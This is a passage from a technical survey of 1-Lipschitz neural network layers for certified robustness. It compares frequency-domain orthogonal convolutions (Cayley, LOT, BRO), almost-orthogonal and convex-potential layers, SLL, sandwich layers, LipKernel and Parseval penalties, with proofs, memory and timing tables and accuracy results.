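*Orthogonium* (Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues, 2025) collects these methods in a library for PyTorch, a machine-learning toolkit. AOC is its default convolution. The library also contains several layers that are 1-Lipschitz without preserving every length, and a revised SOC that computes the exponential of the kernel itself once per weight update. The network then applies one large kernel instead of the original SOC's series of convolutions, without storing the intermediate images. The speed-up is limited because standard software runs small kernels most efficiently. Merging the convolutions also loses the original SOC's exact treatment of zero-padded borders.

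According to Boissin and colleagues, AOC takes at most 1.13 times as long as an ordinary convolution on ImageNet with batches of 256 images. The ratio is low because the program builds each kernel once per training step, however many images are in the batch. In the table above, AOC adds 102 milliseconds at 128 images, 70 at 256 and 72 at 512, while the rest of the step grows with the batch. The ratio therefore falls from 1.75 at 128 images to 1.25 at 256 and 1.13 at 512. The library's figure of 1.13 for 256 images may reflect faster code or a mix-up of the two batch sizes.

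The ratio also leaves out the time added by circular padding, since the ordinary network in the comparison used it too. It covers only a single training step, and networks with large certificates usually need many more steps. For ImageNet, *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme* reports 90 passes through the training images for an AOC network tuned for clean accuracy and 300 for one tuned for certified accuracy. If an ordinary network also needs 90 passes, and each AOC step takes 1.13 times as long, the network tuned for certified accuracy takes about 3.8 times as long to train. For CIFAR-10, the two AOC networks took 150 and 3,000 passes, and the one tuned for certified accuracy had 18 times as many parameters.

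## What is gained and lost by working with frequencies instead of pixels?

BCOP and SOC build a length-preserving convolution by combining simpler ones. Another family of layers works on the Fourier blocks, the n² matrices of size c × c that describe a circular convolution with c channels on an n × n image. The layer preserves length if and only if every block does. Long-established formulas turn an ordinary matrix into an orthogonal one, so a program can apply such a formula to each block separately without searching for small orthogonal kernels.

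In each training step, the program carries out four operations:

1. It pads a freely trainable kernel with zeros to the size of the image and takes the Fourier transform of both. Each frequency then has a block V and a list x of the image's channel values.
2. It uses the formula to turn each block V into a block W that preserves length.
3. It multiplies W by x at every frequency.
4. It transforms the results back into pixels.

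The blocks contain complex numbers, but the output is real. The blocks of a real kernel at opposite frequencies, (u, v) and (−u, −v), are complex conjugates, meaning they differ only in the sign of their imaginary parts. The formulas below turn conjugate blocks into conjugate results, so the imaginary parts cancel in the last operation. Because of this symmetry, the program also only has to process about half of the blocks.

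This approach removes some of the barriers between the separate pieces of the space of orthogonal convolutions. For example, on a ring of three pixels with one channel, the layer that leaves the image in place has the blocks 1, 1 and 1. The layer that shifts it by one pixel has the block 1 and two complex numbers of size 1, at angles of 120° and −120°. Training can gradually turn the last two blocks from 0° to these angles while the layer continues to preserve length. Halfway, at 60° and −60°, the kernel is (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), the exception to the one-channel theorem. This path exists because the kernels are allowed to cover the whole ring. Some barriers remain on rings with an even number of pixels, because the block for a row that alternates between +1 and −1 is a real number of size 1 and cannot move gradually from 1 to −1.

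### The Cayley transform

Trockman and Kolter (2021), in *Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform*, introduced the approach with a formula that needs one matrix inverse per block. Let V* be the conjugate transpose of V, which is the transpose with the sign of every imaginary part reversed. The matrix A = V − V* then satisfies A* = −A, and the new block is

W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

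With one channel, A is an imaginary number ia and W is (1 − ia)/(1 + ia). The numerator and the denominator have the same size, so W has size 1. For larger blocks,

W*W = (I − A)⁻¹(I + A)(I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

The two middle factors commute, so the product reduces to I. The inverse always exists because the eigenvalues of A are imaginary, so I + A has no zero eigenvalue.

The formula cannot produce a block with the eigenvalue −1, since 1 − ia never equals −(1 + ia). For example, on a ring with an even number of pixels, a one-channel Cayley layer cannot shift the image by one pixel, because that shift reverses the sign of a row that alternates between 1 and −1. Multiplying W by a fixed diagonal matrix of 1s and −1s can produce the missing cases, but gradient descent cannot learn the signs. Trockman and Kolter tried random signs and saw no improvement.

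Inverting n² blocks takes on the order of n²c³ operations, while the number of operations needed to build a BCOP kernel does not depend on image size. On the large network from the 2019 comparison, where most layers process small images, one pass through CIFAR-10 took 9 seconds with Cayley layers and 21 with BCOP. With six times as many channels, Cayley layers took 133 seconds and BCOP took 1,051. In a wide residual network whose layers process larger images, Cayley layers were slower, taking 211 seconds compared with 109 for BCOP and 48 for ordinary convolutions.

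The gain in accuracy was small. When Trockman and Kolter trained the large network with each type of layer under the same conditions, certified accuracy at radius 36/255 was 59.2% with Cayley layers and 58.3% with BCOP. Orthogonalising only the flattened kernel gave 57.5%.

### The polar factor

Xu, Li and Li (2022), in *LOT*, used the formula

W = (VV*)^(−1/2) V,

which keeps the directions that V stretches or shrinks but sets every singular value to 1. The result is called the polar factor of V. With one channel, the formula divides a number by its size, so 3 + 4i becomes 0.6 + 0.8i.

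If V is orthogonal, the formula returns it unchanged, so LOT (layer-wise orthogonal training) can represent every orthogonal kernel of the chosen size, including those that BCOP and the Cayley transform miss. Multiplying V by a positive number does not change W, whereas in SOC smaller weights bring the layer closer to the identity, which biases training.

The inverse square root has no simple formula, so LOT approximates it with Newton's method. Starting from Y = VV* and Z = I, each step computes M = ½(3I − ZY) and replaces Y by YM and Z by MZ. Z converges to the inverse square root if V is first scaled so that I − VV* has a spectral norm below 1. In exact arithmetic, ZV takes the same sequence of values as in the Björck and Bowie algorithm that BCOP uses. LOT runs ten steps on every block and must keep the intermediate matrices in memory to compute the gradients.

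Small singular values are a problem because each step enlarges them by at most half. A value of 0.001 is still below 0.06 after ten steps. A layer with singular values this small is still 1-Lipschitz, but it shrinks the gradient. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* that, with a common random initialisation, LOT's blocks were far from orthogonal even after 50 steps. In exact arithmetic, 50 steps would bring even a value of 0.00001 close to 1, so rounding errors are probably part of the cause.

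Xu and colleagues started most layers at V = I instead of at random values. They also averaged each intermediate layer's output with its input. This keeps the bound at 1 but shortens every vector whose direction the layer changes, so the network no longer preserves length exactly. Averaging still raised certified accuracy from 62.1% to 63.5% in a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10, probably because it made training smoother.

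With a loss and an activation designed for larger certificates, LOT reached 64.3% and SOC 62.6% with 20 layers. With 40 layers, LOT reached 63.5% and SOC 59.0%. LOT also classified the test images in less than half the time SOC took at 40 layers, because its weights are fixed after training and the program can compute all the blocks once in advance.

### The block reflector

Lai and colleagues proposed a formula that needs neither Newton's method nor the inverse of a full-size block. Their matrix V has c rows but only r columns, with r smaller than c, and

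W = I − 2V(V*V)⁻¹V*.

To see that W preserves length, write P for V(V*V)⁻¹V*. Then P* = P, and

P² = V(V*V)⁻¹(V*V)(V*V)⁻¹V* = P,

so P is a projector, like the matrices in BCOP's two-pixel steps. Since W = I − 2P is its own conjugate transpose,

W*W = (I − 2P)² = I − 4P + 4P² = I.

Like a mirror, W reverses the part of a vector that lies along the columns of V and leaves the perpendicular part unchanged. Numerical analysts call such a matrix a block reflector, hence the layer's name, BRO (block reflector orthogonal).

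For example, let V be the single column (1, 1). Then V*V = 2 and VV* is a 2 × 2 matrix of ones, so W has the rows (0, −1) and (−1, 0). It maps (3, 1) to (−1, −3), which has the same length, √10. The vector (3, 1) is the sum of (2, 2), which lies along V, and (1, −1), which is perpendicular to V. W reflects the vector by reversing only the first part, which gives (−2, −2) + (1, −1) = (−1, −3).

Because V has low rank, the kernel has only r/c as many free parameters, and the matrix to invert, V*V, is r × r instead of c × c. With 512 channels and r = 64, inverting it takes about 512 times fewer operations. The multiplications by V then account for most of the computation, which takes on the order of n²c²r operations instead of n²c³. Unlike the Cayley transform, the formula requires the columns of V to be linearly independent at every frequency, because otherwise V*V has no inverse.

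A single BRO layer can represent only a small subset of orthogonal matrices. The eigenvalues of its blocks are all 1 or −1, and applying the layer twice restores the input. It therefore cannot rotate a plane by 90°, since two such rotations make a 180° rotation. It also cannot shift an image of ordinary size by one pixel, since two such shifts move the image by two pixels. Two reflections in a row can produce any rotation of the plane, but networks usually place an activation between them.

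The value of r determines how many mirrors are available. In a dense layer with 512 channels, mirrors with r = 256 have 65,536 degrees of freedom, about half of the 130,816 for all orthogonal matrices. Raising r above 256 adds only a change of sign, because reversing three quarters of the directions is the same as reversing the other quarter and then the whole vector. Lai and colleagues varied r on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small pictures in 100 classes. Raising it from an eighth to a half of the channels increased clean accuracy from 52.8% to 54.1%, but certified accuracy fell from 40.2% to 39.7% and each pass took 1.8 times as long.

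The missing matrices appear to matter little in practice. Lai and colleagues trained ten-layer networks with the design from the SOC experiments, at three widths, using their own loss. On CIFAR-100, certified accuracy at the three widths was 35.5%, 35.8% and 36.1% with LOT, which has no missing matrices, and 35.4%, 36.2% and 36.7% with BRO.

### Large kernels and image borders

All three formulas turn a small free kernel into one that generally covers the whole image. On a ring of four pixels, the one-channel kernel (2, 1) has blocks of sizes 3, √5, 1 and √5. LOT divides each block by its size, and transforming back gives the kernel

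(0.947, 0.224, 0.053, −0.224).

The filter's squared weights add up to 1, and the filter is perpendicular to each of its shifted copies, so convolving with it preserves length on this ring. On longer rings, the weights fade with distance but usually do not reach zero.

The number of blocks depends only on the image size, so Trockman and Kolter could enlarge the free kernel without extra computation. Accuracy improved when they went from 3 × 3 to 5 × 5, but larger kernels did slightly worse. However, the finished layer is no longer a small convolution and needs Fourier transforms even after training, while BCOP and AOC produce an ordinary kernel that standard software runs quickly. Both the Cayley and LOT layers also have to emulate strides by rearranging pixels into channels.

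With circular padding, the left edge of a photograph influences the right edge. Xu and colleagues reduced this effect by adding a margin of zeros around the image before the transform and cutting it off afterwards. Most of what wraps around then lands in the margin or comes from its zeros.

Cutting off the margin also removes part of the signal. Suppose a row has two pixels with values (1, 0). With one zero added at each end, it becomes (0, 1, 0, 0), and the kernel above maps it to (0.224, 0.947, −0.224, 0.053). Keeping only the two middle values leaves a vector of length 0.973, which is 2.7% shorter than the original. The certificate remains valid, since adding zeros doesn't change any distance and removing values never increases one. But the layer is no longer exactly orthogonal, which is consistent with the theorem that rules out orthogonal convolutions with zero padding.

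Xu and colleagues found that the margin improved certified accuracy. Lai and colleagues keep the margin in their ImageNet network instead of cutting it off. Each BRO layer therefore makes the image slightly larger, and a larger stride later in the network compensates. Hu and colleagues suggest that zero padding helps because it gives a network information about position. In LipNeXt, which uses shifts instead of convolutions, they found that circular padding worked better than zero padding once they gave the network explicit position information.

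### Memory and running time

An ordinary convolution stores the same number of weights for any image size. The frequency methods store and process a matrix for every frequency, so their memory for the weights grows with the image's area. The table applies the estimates by Lai and colleagues to one layer with 64 channels on a 32 × 32 image, with ten Newton steps for LOT and r = 32 for BRO. It covers only the work of building the blocks.

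| Method | Multiplications | Numbers in memory |
|---|---|---|
| LOT | 10.7 billion | 168 million |
| Cayley | 268 million | 6.3 million |
| BRO | 134 million | 8.4 million |
| Ordinary 3 × 3 convolution | none | 36,864 |

On a 224 × 224 image, the figures for the three frequency methods are 49 times as large. A single LOT layer would then need about 33 gigabytes at four bytes per number.

BRO's estimated memory use is higher than Cayley's because the estimate assumes every stored matrix is c × c. Several of these matrices are smaller when r is half the number of channels. Using their actual sizes, BRO stores about 4.7 million numbers, fewer than Cayley.

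To compare the layers in practice, Lai and colleagues placed each in the same architecture, trained with millions of generated images on two graphics cards with 48 gigabytes each. They had to reduce the number of backbone layers, the convolutions of equal width in the middle of the network, until LOT and Cayley fitted into memory. The results on CIFAR-10 were as follows:

| Layer | Backbone layers | Parameters | Clean | Certified at 36/255 |
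|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOT | 2 | 59 million | 85.7% | 76.4% |
| Cayley | 6 | 68 million | 86.7% | 77.7% |
| SOC | 12 | 83 million | 86.6% | 78.2% |
| BRO | 12 | 68 million | 87.2% | 78.3% |

The layer counts are only a rough measure of memory, since six Cayley layers also have as many parameters as twelve BRO layers with half rank. Because depth changes along with the formula, the table doesn't show how much of LOT's 1.9-point deficit comes from having only two backbone layers. LOT and BRO had nearly equal accuracy in ten-layer networks on CIFAR-100, which suggests that depth explains much of the deficit.

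Those networks also allow a comparison of running times. The table gives the time per pass relative to BRO, with r at an eighth of the channels:

| Initial channels | Training, SOC | Training, LOT | Prediction, SOC | Prediction, LOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1.1 | 3.0 | 5.9 | 1.6 |
| 48 | 1.0 | 4.1 | 7.9 | 2.7 |
| 64 | 0.8 | 4.7 | 7.8 | 3.6 |

BRO trains much faster than LOT, but the speedup is far smaller than you would expect from the number of multiplications needed to build the blocks. Every frequency method also has to apply the blocks to each image in the batch, and with 512 images per batch this takes most of BRO's time. Compared with SOC, BRO saves time mainly in prediction. In training, it is about as fast as SOC at the smaller widths and slower at the largest.

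On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 64 × 64 images, LOT took three times as long as BRO at the smallest width and ran out of memory at the two larger ones. BRO trained at all three widths, and its certified accuracy rose from 28.1% at the smallest to 28.4% at the largest.

### Complex arithmetic

Complex numbers require more computation, since multiplying two of them normally takes four real multiplications. Skipping half of the blocks offsets part of this. Precision is a more lasting disadvantage. Recent graphics processors are fastest with 16-bit numbers, but Hu and colleagues report that mainstream training software has no similarly compact complex numbers, and that BRO's calculations therefore need about as much memory and computing power as 64-bit arithmetic.

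On ImageNet with eight H100 processors, BRONet, an 86-million-parameter network made mostly of BRO convolutions, took 10.5 minutes per pass through the training images. LipNeXt took 8.9 minutes with a billion parameters. LipNeXt trains with real 16-bit numbers, but it also has no learned convolutions, so BRONet's complex arithmetic accounts for only part of the difference.

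## Can a layer be bounded without preserving length?

A certificate only requires each layer's largest singular value to be at most 1. Orthogonal layers set every singular value to 1, which takes matrix inverses, Fourier transforms or repeated convolutions. A simpler formula can guarantee the bound if the layer leaves the smaller singular values free, but the layer may then shrink its input in some directions and weaken the gradient.

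### Almost-orthogonal layers

Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, proposed a layer called AOL, for almost-orthogonal Lipschitz. It starts from any matrix W and rescales its columns:

1. Compute WᵀW, which contains the dot products of all pairs of columns.
2. Add up the absolute values in each row i of WᵀW to get a sum tᵢ.
3. Multiply column i of W by tᵢ^(−1/2), or by zero if tᵢ is zero.

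For example, let W have the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). Then WᵀW has the rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), whose sums are 2 and 3. The rescaled matrix has the rows (0.707, 0.577) and (0, 0.577), and its singular values are 1 and 0.41. Dividing W by its spectral norm, 1.618, would give singular values of 1 and 0.38.

To prove the bound, let v be any input. The rescaled matrix maps v to Ww, where wᵢ = vᵢ/√tᵢ. Writing M for WᵀW,

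‖Ww‖² = Σ Mᵢⱼwᵢwⱼ ≤ Σ |Mᵢⱼ| · ½(wᵢ² + wⱼ²) = Σ tᵢwᵢ² ≤ ‖v‖².

The first inequality holds because 2ab is never larger than a² + b², and the next step uses the symmetry of M. The layer therefore never makes a vector longer.

If the columns are perpendicular, each tᵢ is the squared length of a column, so the formula scales every column to length 1. It leaves an orthogonal matrix unchanged. For other matrices, the bound can be loose. For three columns of length 1 that lie in a plane at 120° to each other, each tᵢ is 2, and the largest singular value after rescaling is only 0.87. For a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix of independent random numbers, the largest singular value after rescaling is typically about 0.39. Prach and Lampert avoid this problem at the start of training by using matrices with perpendicular columns.

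With the exponent −1/2, the overall scale of W does not affect the result. Hu and colleagues print the exponent as −1, which does not guarantee a bound. If W is half the identity, each sum is 1/4, and dividing W by 1/4 gives a matrix that doubles every length. The exponent −1 is correct for SLL, a type of layer introduced later, which multiplies by W twice.

For a convolution, AOL does not need the full matrix WᵀW. As in Gram iteration, it slides the kernels over one another instead. Let K_ab be the kernel from input channel a to output channel b, let ⋆ stand for sliding one kernel over another, and let s be their relative position. AOL multiplies input channel c by

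d_c = (Σ_a Σ_s |Σ_b (K_ab ⋆ K_cb)(s)|)^(−1/2).

For the one-channel kernel (1/√2, 1/√2), the sum is 2, so the factor is 1/√2 and the new kernel is (½, ½). This kernel averages neighbouring pixels. Its norm on a ring is exactly 1, but it maps a row that alternates between +1 and −1 to zero.

The bound also holds with zero padding. Prach and Lampert prove this by first padding the image so widely that the kernel is applied at every position where it overlaps the image. A convolution with less padding gives the same output with its edges cropped, and cropping never increases the distance between two outputs. A similar proof covers circular padding. The time to compute the factors depends on the kernel, not the image size. After training, the program multiplies the factors into the kernel, and the layer runs as an ordinary convolution.

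### Convex potential layers

*A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2021) treats a residual network as a flow that moves the image a little in each block. The Cayley and SOC layers also fit this picture, as Araujo, Havens and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks*, explain, because they correspond to two numerical methods for following a flow. The 2021 paper introduced the convex potential layer, or CPL, which moves downhill on a convex function:

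x − (2/‖W‖²) · Wᵀσ(Wx + b).

Here σ is ReLU or another activation with slopes between 0 and 1. Every such activation is the derivative of a convex function, which for ReLU is ½ReLU(u)². Summing these functions over the neurons gives a convex function of x with gradient Wᵀσ(Wx + b). The layer therefore performs one step of gradient descent on this function, with step size η = 2/‖W‖².

A step of this size cannot increase the distance between two inputs. Suppose the inputs differ by Δx and the activations' outputs by Δy. The gradients then differ by g = WᵀΔy, and the squared distance after the step is

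‖Δx − ηg‖² = ‖Δx‖² − 2η(Δx·g) + η²‖g‖².

The product Δx·g equals (WΔx)·Δy. Each activation's output changes in the same direction as its input and by no more, so this product is at least ‖Δy‖², which is at least ‖g‖²/‖W‖². The last two terms therefore sum to at most −η(2/‖W‖² − η)‖g‖², which is zero for the chosen step size. Longer steps can break the bound. On the function x²/2, a gradient step of size 2 maps x to −x and preserves distances, while a step of size 3 maps x to −2x and doubles them.

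The formula requires the spectral norm of W. The paper estimates it by power iteration, with one iteration per forward pass in training and 100 iterations for prediction. Power iteration approaches the norm from below, so the layer's step can be slightly too long. An estimate that is 1% too low lets the layer stretch distances by up to 4%.

A residual layer must have as many outputs as inputs. Adding channels of zeros can widen a network, and pooling or a non-square matrix of norm at most 1 can narrow it. *1-Lipschitz Neural Distance Fields* (2024) uses SLL layers and pads the network's input with zeros to the full width. The network's last layer is a weighted sum divided by the length of the weight vector.

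### One inequality for all these layers

Araujo and colleagues found a single condition from which all these layers follow. It adapts LipSDP, the estimator by Fazlyab and colleagues, to one layer of the form

h(x) = Hx + Gσ(Wᵀx + b).

Each column of W now holds the weights of one neuron, so W is the transpose of CPL's matrix. Let Δu = WᵀΔx be the change in the activations' inputs and Δh = HΔx + GΔy the change in the layer's output. The layer is 1-Lipschitz if there are nonnegative numbers λₖ such that

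‖Δx‖² − ‖Δh‖² ≥ 2 Σ λₖ Δyₖ(Δuₖ − Δyₖ)

for all values of Δx and Δy. This works because the right-hand side is never negative for actual activations. As a matrix inequality, with Λ the diagonal matrix of the λₖ, the condition concerns a symmetric matrix of four blocks. It has I − HᵀH and 2Λ − GᵀG on the diagonal and −HᵀG − WΛ in the upper right corner, and it must have no negative eigenvalues.

If G and Λ are zero, the condition reduces to H having a spectral norm of at most 1, as in an ordinary linear layer. A residual layer has H = I, so ‖Δx‖² cancels and Δx appears only in products with Δy. These products could have either sign and any size, so their coefficients must be zero, which requires G = −WΛ. With T = 2Λ⁻¹, the layer becomes x − 2WT⁻¹σ(Wᵀx + b), and the condition becomes

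WᵀW ⪯ T,

meaning that T − WᵀW has no negative eigenvalues. The same condition makes the linear layer WT^(−1/2)x + b 1-Lipschitz. Every diagonal matrix T that satisfies it therefore gives two layers:

| Diagonal entries of T | Linear layer | Residual layer |
|---|---|---|
| ‖W‖² | spectral scaling | CPL |
| 1, with WᵀW = I | orthogonal layer | its residual version |
| row sums of absolute values in WᵀW | AOL | its residual version |
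| weighted row sums | weighted AOL | SLL |

SLL, the SDP-based Lipschitz layer (SDP stands for semidefinite program), is Araujo and colleagues' own. It gives each neuron a trainable positive number qᵢ and uses

tᵢ = Σⱼ |WᵀW|ᵢⱼ · qⱼ/qᵢ.

The proof is the same as for AOL, except that it replaces wᵢ² + wⱼ² with (qⱼ/qᵢ)wᵢ² + (qᵢ/qⱼ)wⱼ², which is also at least 2|wᵢwⱼ|. For the 2 × 2 example, setting q₁ = q₂ gives AOL's sums, 2 and 3. If q₂/q₁ = 1.618, both sums are 2.618, the square of W's spectral norm, as in CPL. Training can therefore move gradually between these two choices of T.

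SLL also avoids power iteration. In networks with 236 million parameters, one pass through CIFAR-10 took 105 seconds with SLL and 163 with CPL.

Araujo and colleagues also proved that, among the choices of T that can be shown valid using unweighted row sums, AOL's brings WT^(−1/2) closest to an orthogonal matrix. The condition WᵀW ⪯ T permits better choices, but finding them would require solving a semidefinite program for every layer, which is impractical in large networks.

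The first SLL code did not satisfy the condition. It added 10⁻⁶ to qᵢ in the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, which made tᵢ too small. In a layer with a single neuron and qᵢ = 10⁻⁶, this would halve tᵢ, and the layer could triple distances. Kai Hu reported the error, and Araujo and colleagues published corrected results, using exponentials to keep the weights positive. For their largest CIFAR-10 network, certified accuracy fell from 65.8% to 64.8% at radius 36/255 and from 27.3% to 20.6% at radius 1.

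### Sandwich layers

A layer without a residual connection has H = 0, and the matrix inequality then becomes GᵀG + ΛWᵀWΛ ⪯ 2Λ. Wang and Manchester (2023), in *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks*, satisfy it with the sandwich layer,

h(x) = √2 AᵀΨσ(√2 Ψ⁻¹Bx + b), where AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I.

The diagonal matrix Ψ has trainable positive entries. A version of the Cayley transform for non-square matrices computes A and B from free parameters. With Λ = Ψ², the two terms on the left of the inequality are 2ΨAAᵀΨ and 2ΨBBᵀΨ, which add up to 2Λ.

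The function |x| shows what this layer adds. Let B be the column (1/√2, −1/√2), let A be the 2 × 2 matrix whose entries are all ½, and let Ψ = I and b = 0. The layer then works as follows:

1. Multiplying x by √2B gives (x, −x).
2. ReLU sets the negative entry to zero, so the two entries now add up to |x|.
3. Multiplying by √2Aᵀ gives (|x|/√2, |x|/√2), which has length |x|.

Both matrices have spectral norm √2, so multiplying their norms gives a Lipschitz bound of 2, but the layer is 1-Lipschitz. A ReLU network cannot represent |x| if every matrix has norm at most 1, but sandwich layers can because their condition constrains two matrices and the activation between them jointly.

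Wang and Manchester proved that their formula produces every feed-forward network for which LipSDP certifies the chosen bound, and no others. Earlier methods, such as the one in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (2020), imposed LipSDP's condition through constrained optimisation, which according to Wang and Manchester became a major bottleneck at about 1,000 neurons. Networks defined by a formula can be trained with ordinary gradient descent instead.

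To see how much of the permitted slope each type of layer uses, Wang and Manchester trained networks with eight hidden layers to fit a square wave. The wave jumps between 0 and 1, so the best fit needs the steepest slope that the bound allows. The table gives the steepest slope found as a percentage of the bound L:

| Bound | AOL | Orthogonal | SLL | Sandwich |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L = 1 | 77.2 | 74.1 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
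| L = 5 | 45.2 | 72.8 | 90.5 | 99.3 |
| L = 10 | 47.9 | 64.5 | 67.9 | 94.0 |

In the sandwich network with a bound of 1, the product of the weight matrices' norms was 65.9. The comparison probably understates how well AOL and orthogonal layers can do, since they usually use MaxMin and the experiments used ReLU by default. CPL, SLL and sandwich layers can't use MaxMin because their proofs require an activation that acts on each number separately.

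For convolutions, Wang and Manchester build A and B separately for each Fourier frequency. The layer therefore needs circular padding, and after training it still needs Fourier transforms or a kernel as large as the image.

### LipKernel

*LipKernel* also exploits the interaction between layers, but it produces small, ordinary kernels. It describes a convolution as a type of state-space system called the Roesser model, which reads the image pixel by pixel and updates two memories at each step. One memory holds the most recent pixels of the current row, and the other carries unfinished sums from row to row. The output at a pixel combines the unfinished sum from the rows above with contributions from the stored pixels and the current one. For 3 × 3 kernels with 64 input and 64 output channels, each memory holds 128 numbers, whatever the size of the image.

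To bound the layer, one compares two images. The difference between their memory contents receives a nonnegative value called the stored energy, a weighted sum of squares and products of its entries. Let Δu be the difference between the layer's inputs at a pixel, Δv the difference before the activation and Δy the difference after it. The layer must satisfy

Δuᵀ X₋ Δu − Δyᵀ X Δy ≥ (increase in stored energy) + 2 Σ λₖ Δyₖ(Δvₖ − Δyₖ).

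This is a dissipativity inequality, a condition from control theory that prevents a system from releasing more energy than it receives. X₋ and X are positive definite matrices that define distance before and after the layer. The memories start at zero, which is equivalent to zero padding, so the stored energy also starts at zero. Since it can never become negative, the output energy summed over all pixels is at most the input energy.

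The matrix X of one layer serves as X₋ in the next. For a network with bound L, the first layer uses X₋ = L²I and the last uses X = I, so the inequalities combine into the usual Lipschitz bound. In between, X can weight some directions more than others. One layer may then stretch a direction that the next layer shrinks, even though neither layer would be acceptable in a chain of 1-Lipschitz layers. In a small example with two neurons per layer, weighting directions differently gives a bound of 1 for the whole network, while weighting them equally gives almost 2.

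For the 64-channel layer above, the matrix inequality has 384 rows. In LipSDP, the outputs of such a layer on a 32 × 32 image alone take up 65,536 rows. The program does not need a solver, because it computes the kernel in two stages:

1. It computes the weights of the stored energy, first for the memory of pixels and then for the memory of unfinished sums. The formula is a finite sum because old pixels leave the memory after a fixed number of steps.
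2. It uses the Cayley transform to compute the remaining kernel entries, with SLL's weighted row sums ensuring that a required matrix is positive definite.

Strided convolutions fit into the same scheme, as do average and maximum pooling. Maximum pooling requires X to be diagonal.

The finished kernel makes prediction fast. On a laptop, LipKernel layers with random weights took from under 1 millisecond to about 100 milliseconds, depending on the image size and the number of channels. Sandwich layers and orthogonal Cayley layers took from about 10 milliseconds to more than 10 seconds. The paper's prediction times for sandwich layers include computing matrix inverses. A program could compute these once after training, which would narrow the gap.

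The trained networks were small, with two convolutional layers of 16 and 32 channels followed by two dense layers, and classified handwritten digits from MNIST. With L = 1 and no pooling, LipKernel reached 96.6% clean accuracy and 95.6% certified accuracy at radius 36/255, slightly less than sandwich layers. These experiments do not show whether the method can train networks large enough for colour photographs.

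### Speed and lost signal

Avoiding exact orthogonality often saves time. In the comparison by Araujo and colleagues, an SLL network with 41 million parameters took 20 seconds per pass through CIFAR-10. A Cayley network with 21 million took 30 seconds, and an SOC network with 27 million took 52. On CIFAR-100, however, Wang and Manchester found that an AOL network took 73 seconds per pass, while an orthogonal network of the same size took 55. Their AOL layers did not support strides, so the convolutions processed full-size images until a pooling layer at the end. The AOL network also had lower clean accuracy, 31.6% compared with 52.2%. Lost signal may be one reason, but the missing strides and the use of ReLU could also have contributed.

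AOL can lose signal quickly. The 2 × 2 example shrinks one direction to 0.41 of its length, and ten such layers would shrink a vector to 0.013% of its length if it lay in the weakest direction at every layer. Residual layers lose signal differently. If all neurons are active, CPL multiplies a direction with singular value s by 1 − 2s²/‖W‖². It leaves directions with s = 0 unchanged and reverses those with s = ‖W‖, so both keep their length. It removes directions with s = ‖W‖/√2.

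Perpendicular columns also prevent SLL from shortening gradients. The layer is then a reflection, like a block of the BRO layer, for every on-off pattern of the ReLUs, so it preserves the length of every gradient.

Training seems to favour such matrices. Prach and Lampert argue that other matrices reduce the range of the network's outputs, which makes a low loss harder to achieve. In one trained AOL layer with 192 channels and 3 × 3 kernels, they found that most diagonal entries of WᵀW were close to 1 and most others close to 0. However, they initialise such layers to the identity, so this shows only that the layer stayed nearly orthogonal. In a layer of another AOL network, some off-diagonal entries were clearly nonzero.

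Hu and colleagues observe more broadly that AOL, CPL and SLL layers end training nearly orthogonal, even if they did not start that way. If so, the trained layers shrink their inputs little in any direction, although they could, and their main benefit is that they approach orthogonality without computing it exactly.

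## Can a penalty or the optimiser enforce the bound instead of the layer?

If layers drift towards orthogonality even when their formula does not require it, a penalty in the loss might be enough to keep them there. So might the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into new weights. The layers could then remain ordinary convolutions with freely trained weights.

### Parseval networks

Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, proposed the penalty

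(β/2) · ‖WᵀW − I‖²

for each weight matrix W. Here ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries, and β sets the strength of the penalty, which is smallest when all singular values equal one.

The gradient of ‖WᵀW − I‖² is 4W(WᵀW − I). With a suitably scaled step, gradient descent on the penalty therefore replaces W by

W − βW(WᵀW − I) = (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW.

For β = ½, this update is 1.5W − 0.5WWᵀW, which is one step of the Björck and Bowie algorithm that BCOP uses to orthogonalise its matrices. Brau and colleagues conclude that, with the right step size, gradient descent on the penalty performs the same computation as projecting onto the orthogonal matrices, except that training stops it early.

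Cisse and colleagues ran this update once after each training step, because running it to convergence would have taken too long and could have moved the weights far from where the training step had put them. They chose β by validation, which gave 0.0003 on CIFAR.

The method loses its guarantee because β is so small. The update changes a singular value σ to σ + βσ(1 − σ²). A single full step, with β = ½, would restore the bound, since it takes any singular value of 2 or less to at most 1. Such a step takes 1.1 to 0.985, whereas a step with β = 0.0003 takes it to 1.09993. With the smaller β, an excess over 1 takes about 1,150 steps to halve, or three passes through CIFAR-10 in batches of 128, and it never reaches zero.

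Meanwhile, the classification loss keeps changing the singular values. If it raises one by 0.0001 per step, this increase balances the pull back towards 1 when the singular value reaches about 1.137, and the product over 20 such layers is 13 instead of 1. The singular values that Cisse and colleagues plotted cluster tightly around 1, but a certificate requires knowing how far above 1 the largest one is.

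For convolutions, the penalty acts on the flattened kernel, and the layer divides its output by the square root of the number of overlapping patches. A valid bound for a 3 × 3 kernel requires dividing by 3. This division may make the layer shrink its input severely even when the flattened kernel is orthogonal, as with the flattened-kernel scaling in the 2019 comparison. A Parseval network also replaces the sum of two branches in a residual network with a weighted average, whose weights are trained, to keep the bound at 1. The last layer has only weight decay, an ordinary penalty on large weights.

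Cisse and colleagues tested their networks with attacks and issued no certificates. On CIFAR-10, the network trained with their penalty had a clean accuracy of 96.3%, compared with 95.6% for an ordinary network. Under a one-step attack whose perturbation was about 1% of the image's length, its accuracy was 81.8%, compared with 76.6% for the ordinary network. Adversarial training without the penalty reached 86.8% under the same attack, and adding the penalty raised this only to 86.9%. One-step attacks are weak, so stronger ones might have reduced all the accuracies under attack.

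### LiResNet

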